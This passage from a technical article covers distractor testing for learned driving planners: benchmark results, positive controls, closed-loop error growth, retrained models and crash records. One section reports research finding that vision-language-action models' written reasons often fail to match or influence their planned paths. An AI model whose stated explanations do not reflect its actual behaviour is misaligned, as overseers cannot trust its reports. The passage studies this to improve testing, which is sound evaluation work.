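*HEAL* (2025) applies a similar idea to household robots. A language model rewrites the robot's task to mention up to three irrelevant objects. For example, an instruction to find a basket of clothes now says to find it "past the microwave", although the list of relevant objects does not include a microwave. This is only partly a distractor test, because the new wording implies that the microwave is on the way to the basket, and a robot that looks for it may be following its instructions. By contrast, the line about B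 in the merge prompt is true and does not suggest any action.

Tests that add an irrelevant sentence to arithmetic problems give a reason to expect that planners built on language models can be distracted, but they don't measure how often this happens in driving. Unlike the added sentence, a car that is irrelevant now may become relevant later, so a planner has to keep track of it.

### Asking a model whether an object matters

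A tester can also ask a vision-language-action model directly whether a car matters. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, put 7,285 such questions about recorded city traffic to ten driving models and three general models that take images and text. They sorted visible objects into three groups:

- An active object affects what the ego is doing. Without it, the ego would have driven differently.
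- A dormant object has no effect now but could have one within half a second, such as a pedestrian about to step off the kerb.
- A distractor is any other visible object.

These distractors were part of the recorded scene, not added by a tester. Because of the half-second limit, they could also include vehicles that matter later in the manoeuvre, such as a car that will close the next gap in a merge three seconds later.

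A language model generated the initial labels, and people reviewed all of them. They corrected the labels in 46% of the scenes, most often because the model had marked an irrelevant object as a cause. An independent reviewer later checked 365 questions and disagreed with three of the answers.

Two types of question closely resemble a distractor test. One asks whether an irrelevant object caused the ego's current behaviour. The other is a verbal deletion test, which asks whether removing the object would change that behaviour. The table gives the share of correct answers for seven of the models.

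| Model | Active objects, all questions | Distractors, all questions | Did it cause the behaviour? | Would removing it change anything? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos-Reason-2 (general) | 69% | 72% | 70% | 78% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B (general) | 57% | 73% | 65% | 88% |
| ImpromptuVLA-7B | 69% | 72% | 59% | 93% |
| OpenREAD | 70% | 61% | 41% | 87% |
| Orion | 30% | 78% | 94% | 80% |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 46% | 33% | 17% | 38% |
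| SimLingo | 45% | 26% | 14% | 24% |

Orion has the best score on distractors and one of the worst on active objects. A model that denies every influence would produce the same pattern. But Orion's score on active objects is low partly because it got every multiple-choice question wrong, probably by not answering in the required format.

The last two columns cover only yes/no questions, so random guessing would score about 50%. Scores of 14% or 17% therefore suggest a systematic error or a bias in answering. The scoring program also marked replies wrong if it could not parse them.

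Eight of the ten driving models scored higher on active objects than on distractors, while two of the three general models did the reverse. Chembu and colleagues conclude that training for driving makes models attribute their behaviour to conspicuous but irrelevant objects. The results for Alpamayo-1.5 support this. It was correct on 33% of distractors, while Cosmos-Reason-2, which they treat as its parent model, was correct on 72%. But they did not retrain any model, so they cannot tell which part of the training was responsible.

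A model that scores poorly on questions about distractors may still produce plans that react little to irrelevant objects. Alpamayo-1.5 answered two-thirds of the distractor questions incorrectly, yet Yang and colleagues found that its plans changed less around harmless pedestrians than those of five other policies. Across the 13 models in *CausalDriveBench*, the accuracy of the answers was almost uncorrelated with the accuracy of the planned paths (r = −0.1).

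The benchmark also checks some plans after describing a change to the scene, but only where the change should alter the ego's behaviour. It therefore does not test whether the plan stays the same when an irrelevant object disappears. Orion would probably do well on such a test for the wrong reason, since it kept practically the same path in 98.7% of the cases that required a different one.

### Stated reasons and planned paths

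Many vision-language-action models explain their plans by default. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (Foutter, Cercola and colleagues, 2026) measured how well the explanations fit the plans. Their planner outputs a description of the scene, a reason and an action such as "yield", and then a path. The researchers used another model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to judge whether these parts agreed in about 20,000 scenes from Germany.

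After imitation training, the written action fitted the written reason in 95% of scenes, but the path fitted the reason in only 43%. Further training to improve the path's accuracy raised the path's agreement with the reason to 59%. Training that also rewarded consistency raised it to 71%, but with a slightly larger average path error (4.32 m instead of 4.17 m). Gemini also supplied the labels for the consistency reward, so some of that gain may reflect Gemini's way of judging.

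A planner's stated reason can match its path without having produced it, because the network could calculate the path directly from the images and write the reason separately. To find out, a tester has to change the reason and see whether the path changes too.

*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports such a test, in which the researchers replaced the driving decision in a model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, then let the model finish its plan. Its scores stayed high, at 92.4 in open loop and 92.2 in closed loop. Replacing the camera images with a contradictory scene also made almost no difference. Such a model would pass any distractor test based on images, because its plan hardly depends on the images.

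Chembu and colleagues ran a similar test on one scene, in which the ego vehicle was accelerating through a green light. They replaced each model's written reasoning with five alternatives, including an emergency stop for a red light and a left turn. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not change, and OpenREAD's changed only when they also hid the camera images. The written reasoning can therefore fail to affect the path, though one scene is not enough to establish how common this is.

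In *GridDriver*, Winter, Engel and colleagues (2026) trained a model that can write its explanation before or after planning the path. On their research vehicle, the model plans the path first, so the explanation cannot influence that path.

### Why a correct answer is not enough

B can influence a model's plan even when the model correctly labels B irrelevant, because the label and the plan are separate outputs. Asking about B also adds words about it to the input that are absent when the model drives. In a text planner, the action usually follows the reasoning in the same reply, so the two may be more closely linked, but the tester still has to check that link.

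The tester should first record the plans with and without B, then ask the model about B in a separate run. Suppose the model correctly calls B irrelevant in 180 of 200 scenes, but adding B changes its decision in 24. If the answers are unrelated to the decision changes, the model will have answered correctly in about 22 of those 24 scenes, and a tester who relied on its answers would miss those changes.

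If the plan changes, the tester can look for the cause in the explanation. For example, if a sentence mentions traffic from behind, the tester can delete it, let the model continue from the edited text, and see whether the original decision returns. The tester should keep the scene and random seed fixed, as in the comparison by Manalu and colleagues. If the decision does not return, B probably affects the plan through something other than that sentence.

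Positive controls are just as necessary for these models. Foutter and colleagues edited hazards such as fires and oncoming vehicles into 66 recorded scenes, each requiring a different plan. Alpamayo-1.5 planned an appropriate path in 15% of the scenes, and both its path and its reasoning were appropriate in about 5%. The planner trained for consistency reached 32% and 8%. The two models differ by about two scenes on the combined measure, and none of the models had trained on AI-generated images. Even so, a model that reacts this weakly to hazards would also look robust to distractors.

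## When a change in behaviour is a fault

After showing that a distractor changes a plan by more than the noise floor, a tester still has to decide whether the change matters. Sorting reactions by their consequences is more useful than sorting them by size. An ego vehicle that enters an empty main road ten metres later than before harms nobody, but half a second of hesitation in the middle of a left turn can cause a crash.

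### Three kinds of reaction

The mildest kind of change is variation within the safety margin, where the manoeuvre stays the same and every gap stays above a minimum that the tester set before the test. Suppose all cars in the merge drive at 25 m/s, with F 100 m behind the ego and B 150 m behind F. If adding B makes the ego enter the road 3 m further back, F is 3.9 s behind it instead of 4 s. In the left turn, suppose the oncoming car is 9 s away and the ego needs 4 s to cross. If a car driving away on another arm makes the ego start 0.3 s later, the ego clears the lane 4.7 s before the oncoming car arrives instead of 5 s, and neither this change nor the one in the merge affects anyone.

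Needless caution means refusing a safe gap or braking without a reason. If B makes the ego wait for F in the same merge, the ego has to let F catch up by 100 m. With the ego at 15 m/s, this takes 10 s and uses 150 m of ramp, and returning to 25 m/s at 1.5 m/s² takes another 133 m. With less than about 280 m of ramp left, the ego would have to enter slowly or stop at the end, and any car behind it would have to brake too.

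In the left turn, an ego that refuses the 9 s gap while still at the line only loses time. If it has already started to turn and then stops with its front in the oncoming lane, it makes a safe gap dangerous. Testers should therefore classify a reaction by its effect on the gaps, because slowing down is not always cautious.

Lost caution means that the distractor stops the policy from acting as cautiously as it rightly did without it. Suppose the ego drives at 20 m/s and F is 8 m behind at 25 m/s. Without B the ego yields, but with B it merges ahead of F. If F's driver takes a second to react, the gap shrinks to 3 m, and F then has to brake at about 4.2 m/s² to avoid a collision, which is just above the limit typically used in MOBIL for a new follower. In the left turn, the ego rightly waits when the oncoming car is 3 s away. When a distractor is present, it turns and is still in the oncoming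 car's lane when that car arrives.

A test needs both base scenes in which the ego should go, which can reveal only needless caution, and base scenes in which it should yield, which can reveal only lost caution. Each fault needs its own limit, because being needlessly cautious in ten merges does not make up for cutting in front of F in another.

### From one plan to a whole drive

In closed loop, the policy may react to B again each time it makes a new plan. A simple model shows how much can depend on what the policy does with its earlier deviations. Let e be how much slower the ego drives than it would without B, d the extra slowing that B causes in each new plan, and g the fraction of the existing deviation that carries over into the next plan:

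$$e_{k+1} = g\,e_k + d$$

Suppose d is 0.1 m/s and the policy makes 20 plans in ten seconds. With g = 0.5, the deviation levels off at 0.2 m/s. After ten seconds, it reaches 1.3 m/s with g = 0.95 and 5.7 m/s with g = 1.1. An open-loop test would measure the same 0.1 m/s in all three cases. If B affects only one plan, the deviation fades whenever g is below 1.

Planners that rely on their own past motion may have high values of g. Tang and colleagues argue that such planners quickly amplify small deviations from the expert's path. Once such a planner has slowed down, its lower speed can lead it to slow down further.

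A small deviation can also have a larger effect by changing a decision. Driving 1 m/s slower for four seconds puts the ego 4 m closer to F, which may be enough to turn a merge into a yield. The learned planners that Hagedorn and colleagues tested got worse abruptly when scenes became too hard, whereas rule-based planners got worse more gradually. A distractor's slight influence may therefore have larger consequences when a learned planner is already near its limit.

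In simulation, an ego that stops yielding to F may still complete the merge without a collision because F brakes for it. Hagedorn and colleagues note that cars controlled by the Intelligent Driver Model brake too hard when another car merges in front of them, and that planners can exploit such passive traffic to raise their scores. The tester should record F's braking as well as collisions to detect this loss of caution.

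### The case for tolerating reactions

Three good arguments support letting a policy react to a car that meets the conditions for irrelevance. A further run can test each one.

The simplest reason a change in behaviour may not be a fault is that several manoeuvres may be correct. *ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) inserts hazards into recorded scenes and accepts a range of responses, such as slowing, stopping, yielding or driving around, depending on the task. A distractor test can similarly accept any plan that keeps the required gaps. If F is 45 m behind and the ego could reasonably merge ahead or yield, switching between the two when B is added is not a fault in that scene. But if B can change this decision, it might also change one where only one choice is right. To find out, the tester can move F to 8 m behind, where the ego should yield, and to 100 m behind, where it should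 merge ahead, and add B again in each case. If B changes neither decision, the tester can tolerate the change at 45 m, provided that the ego finishes the manoeuvre it chose in the closed-loop run instead of switching back and forth.

It is also reasonable to drive more carefully in dense traffic, because more cars block more of the view and make it more likely that one of them brakes or changes lanes unexpectedly. This justifies caution around cars that could reach the ego's path, but not around cars behind a barrier. To check which cars the ego reacts to, the tester can run the scenario again with the same number of cars on the opposite carriageway instead. Slowing down only for the cars on the main road is reasonable, but if the ego slows down equally in both runs, it is probably reacting to the number of cars. At a junction, the tester can compare cars driving away on an arm the ego doesn't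 use with cars waiting to pull out of it.

The third argument, which is harder to dismiss, is that an added car may carry information about what other drivers will do. For example, if a car has just turned off the oncoming road into a side street, the oncoming traffic may have a green light that the ego vehicle may not be able to observe. It is then sensible for the policy to wait a little longer.

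However, a policy trained by imitation may have learned to associate cars behind F with yielding, as in the earlier example of busy roads. That association reflects the habits of the drivers in the training data, and it gives the ego no reason to refuse a gap that it can measure. The tester can distinguish this association from an inference about other drivers by making the information from the added car redundant, for instance by giving the policy the state of the oncoming traffic light or by having F clearly slow down to make room. If the added car still changes the plan, an inference about other drivers is a poor explanation. The tester can also check recorded traffic. If drivers in F's position make room equally often with and without a car at B's distance, B's presence doesn't help to predict F.

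### A policy that ignores every vehicle

Tolerating too little change in behaviour is also risky, because a policy that ignores all other vehicles passes every distractor test. PDM-Open, one of the planners compared by Hagedorn and colleagues, is such a policy. It is a trained network that receives only a reference path and the ego vehicle's own state, so an added car cannot directly change its plan, even when it is about to hit that car.

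Positive controls expose such a policy, but reporting the two pass rates separately still omits important information. Suppose a tester sets up 100 merges in which the ego should yield to F and enter behind it, and runs each one twice, once with B as a distractor 6 s behind F and once with B as a positive control 2 s behind F. The table gives invented results for two policies, P and Q.

| | Correct response to the positive control | No correct response |
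|---|---|---|
| **Plan unchanged by the distractor** | P: 60, Q: 30 | P: 10, Q: 40 |
| **Plan changed by the distractor** | P: 0, Q: 30 | P: 30, Q: 0 |

Both policies ignore the distractor, a harmless car, in 70 merges and respond correctly to the positive control, a relevant car, in 60, so they score the same on each test. But P handles both cars correctly in 60 merges and Q in only 30. Q mostly treats the two cars alike, ignoring both in 40 merges and reacting to both in 30. P has a stranger fault. In 30 merges, it reacts to the harmless car and fails to respond properly to the relevant one.

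A policy that ignores every vehicle would have all 100 merges in the top right cell, while one that waits for every added car would have them all in the bottom left. The tester should therefore run both tests on the same base scenes and report all four counts.

### Large changes that did not avoid the hazard

The table counts correct responses because a planner may change its plan in a positive control and still choose the wrong one. *ExceptionDrive* shows how often this can happen. Luo and colleagues used an image editor to insert hazards such as blocked lanes and damaged road surfaces into recorded city scenes, producing 3,181 pairs of original and edited scenes. They gave seven planners both versions with the same navigation command and driving history. People checked 168 of the edits and accepted 163.

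The recorded human path may run straight through the new hazard, so the researchers could not use it as the correct answer. Instead, they marked a region around each hazard and checked whether the planned path, widened to the size of the car, entered it. They also calculated a clearance score:

$$HCC = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(1 - u_i)\,\min\left(\frac{d_i}{d_{safe}},\ 1\right)$$

Here u is 1 if the plan enters the region and 0 otherwise, d is the plan's smallest distance from the region, and d_safe is the required distance. A plan that passes at half the required distance scores 0.5.

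| Planner | Plan displacement | Plans entering the hazard region | Clearance score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impromptu VLA | 2.20 m | 78.9% | 19.6% |
| AutoVLA | 1.97 m | 81.9% | 10.4% |
| LightEMMA | 1.68 m | 79.5% | 18.7% |
| VAD | 1.68 m | 80.3% | 13.9% |
| ST-P3 | 1.57 m | 78.1% | 21.0% |
| OmniDrive | 1.40 m | 83.4% | 9.5% |
| DrivoR | 1.25 m | 92.1% | 4.9% |

Impromptu VLA changed its plans most, but ST-P3 entered fewer hazard regions and kept better clearance with 29% less displacement. AutoVLA had the second-largest displacement and one of the lowest clearance scores. Displacement is still somewhat informative, since DrivoR changed its plans least and did worst. Among the other six planners, though, displacement correlates only weakly with the share of plans entering the hazard region (r = −0.3).

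Luo and colleagues describe three patterns of failure. Some plans hardly change and run into the hazard, some change in the wrong direction or by too little, and some avoid the hazard but pass too close. A positive control that measures only displacement would miss the second and third. For example, in the merge with B 2 s behind F, the ego should wait for B. A policy that instead speeds up and cuts in ahead of F fails, even though its plan has changed a lot.

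The tests are open-loop, so the percentages are harder to interpret as a measure of driving. Knowing how many of the original plans cross the same regions would also help, because the difference would show how much seeing the hazard improved the plans.

Luo and colleagues also gave a general language model written warnings about possible hazards. With the warnings, 71% of its decisions were acceptable, up from 52%, and 29% were not cautious enough, down from 46%. Every scene in this test contained a hazard, so a system that always warns would have done well too. Scenes with a harmless object in place of the hazard would show whether the warnings also cause needless caution.

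### What a repair has to show

Unlike test-time masking, CaDeT and CausalVAD retrain the network. A convincing repair should make the policy more stable around distractors while preserving its correct responses to relevant vehicles. Neither study tests both directly.

*CaDeT* (Pourkeshavarz, Zhang and Rasouli, 2024) is a motion forecaster, unrelated to the planner audit with nearly the same name. It splits the network's information about the scene into a causal part and a spurious part. The more attention a neighbour gets in one part, the less it gets in the other. Training randomly varies the spurious part and penalises the network if its error varies as a result. The trained model forecasts using only the causal part.

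The study tested the model's stability by deleting all non-causal road users from the labelled Waymo scenes. The average shift in error was 0.026 m, or 8% of the original error, compared with 20% for MTR. The study did not include the matching test with causal road users deleted. The model probably does not ignore everyone, because its error on complete scenes was 0.545 m, compared with 0.605 m for MTR, and Jost and colleagues found that MTR's error rises considerably without any neighbours. But average accuracy could still hide a weaker response to the few cars that matter most. Neither the study nor earlier work that dropped road users during training shows how a model handles an added car.

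CausalVAD is a retrained version of the camera-based planner VAD-tiny. Tang and colleagues first group the planner's internal descriptions of objects, roads and traffic into typical contexts. The new network then estimates how much of each description merely reflects such a context and subtracts that part. For example, most cars on straight lanes keep going straight, so a planner could overlook one that is starting to cut in.

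The stability tests in the CausalVAD paper do not add or remove a vehicle. One test added strong noise to the planner's internal information about other road users, which raised the average planning error from 0.74 to 0.98 m for VAD-tiny and from 0.54 to 0.63 m for CausalVAD. The paper presents this as proof that the retraining removed false associations, but the noise affects relevant and irrelevant road users alike. A planner that had only learned to rely less on information about other cars would also be more stable. When another test set the ego vehicle's speed reading to zero, CausalVAD's error rose to 4.80 m, about nine times its original error and almost the same ratio as for VAD-tiny.

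The evidence that CausalVAD still responds to relevant vehicles is indirect, but better than the evidence for CaDeT. Its planned paths led to collisions in 0.11% of cases, down from 0.44%, and its attention shifted to a vehicle cutting in in two illustrated scenes. Its success rate on the closed-loop benchmark Bench2Drive rose from 14% to 19%. These results would be surprising if the planner had stopped reacting to traffic. They don't show whether it became less sensitive to distractors, because overall driving can improve for many reasons.

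A direct test would run the original and the repaired policy on the same merges, with B as a distractor and as a positive control, and also with F removed. Suppose the original policy fails to yield in 2% of the positive controls, a dangerous error, and the repaired one in 4%. To detect this increase with 80% probability, the test would need about 1,100 positive controls per policy, or somewhat fewer if both policies drive the same scenes.

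### What field records can show

Official investigations confirm that needless braking by automated cars causes crashes. They rarely identify an irrelevant vehicle as the cause, and they usually do not establish whether a learned planner was at fault.

The case closest to a distractor comes from the robotaxi company Cruise, which acknowledged in its *Equipment Recall Report* (2024) that its cars could brake unexpectedly when a vehicle or cyclist suddenly approached from behind. Cruise gave three possible reasons: the software mispredicted the follower's path, the follower was so close that the sensors became less precise, or the software reacted wrongly to something ahead that was unrelated to the follower. It identified eight collisions that might be related. Cruise disputed the regulator's view that a recall was necessary, arguing that its cars braked unexpectedly much less often than human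 drivers.

A vehicle approaching fast from behind is relevant because it could hit the ego vehicle. It is a reason to brake less, so a policy that brakes for it is responding wrongly to a relevant vehicle. In the third case, the policy reacts needlessly to something ahead, and the vehicle behind only makes that reaction dangerous.

The regulator's figures also show why counts of hard braking are difficult to use. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2024), which closed the US road safety agency's investigation of Cruise, covers 7,632 hard-braking events and ten crashes, four with injuries. Thresholds such as the rate of deceleration determined which events counted, "without regard to the appropriateness of the braking". The total therefore includes justified emergency stops but leaves out gentle, needless slowing, and it would also miss an ego that refuses a safe gap without braking hard.

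Zoox, another robotaxi company, described two crashes in more detail. In Las Vegas in April 2024, one of its test cars braked unnecessarily hard for a cyclist beside it, and a motorcycle that was apparently trying to overtake hit the car from behind. Four days later in San Francisco, a motorcycle passing between lanes came up quickly behind another Zoox car. The car wrongly predicted a collision and braked, and the motorcycle hit it. NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025) links Zoox's hard braking to four collisions, three with injuries. In the first crash, needless caution clearly endangered the road user behind, though the cyclist may have justified a milder reaction.

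Complaints from drivers are less specific. NHTSA closed a four-year investigation of sudden braking in Teslas that covered 25,900 incidents and no known collisions (*ODI Resume*, 2026). Drivers typically reported losing 10–20 mph within three seconds with no vehicle ahead in their lane, often on sunny roads with shadows. The Teslas could still have been reacting to a car in another lane or behind, which a driver might not think to mention. Complaints also rose around recalls and news coverage, so their number partly reflects publicity. NHTSA stated that closing the case did not mean that no defect exists.

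Records of too little caution have the same limitation. Zoox's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2025) covers 270 vehicles whose software could be overconfident in predicting another car's movement. Avride, which also tests automated cars, recalled 223 vehicles in August 2026 because they might merge or change lanes without yielding, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system*. Both recalls concern relevant vehicles, and neither attributes the error to an additional car. Outsiders often cannot investigate further because the public versions of companies' crash reports have details removed, as Hill and Parkinson (2026) describe for Tesla in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*.

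A crash record covers one drive, but blaming an irrelevant vehicle for the car's behaviour requires a comparison with the same drive without that vehicle. The company that operates the car can often make this comparison by rerunning the planner on its recording of the seconds before a needless stop, deleting one road user at a time, and checking which deletion removes the braking. If deleting a car two lanes away removes it, and repeated runs rule out noise, engineers can use the scene as a new distractor test.
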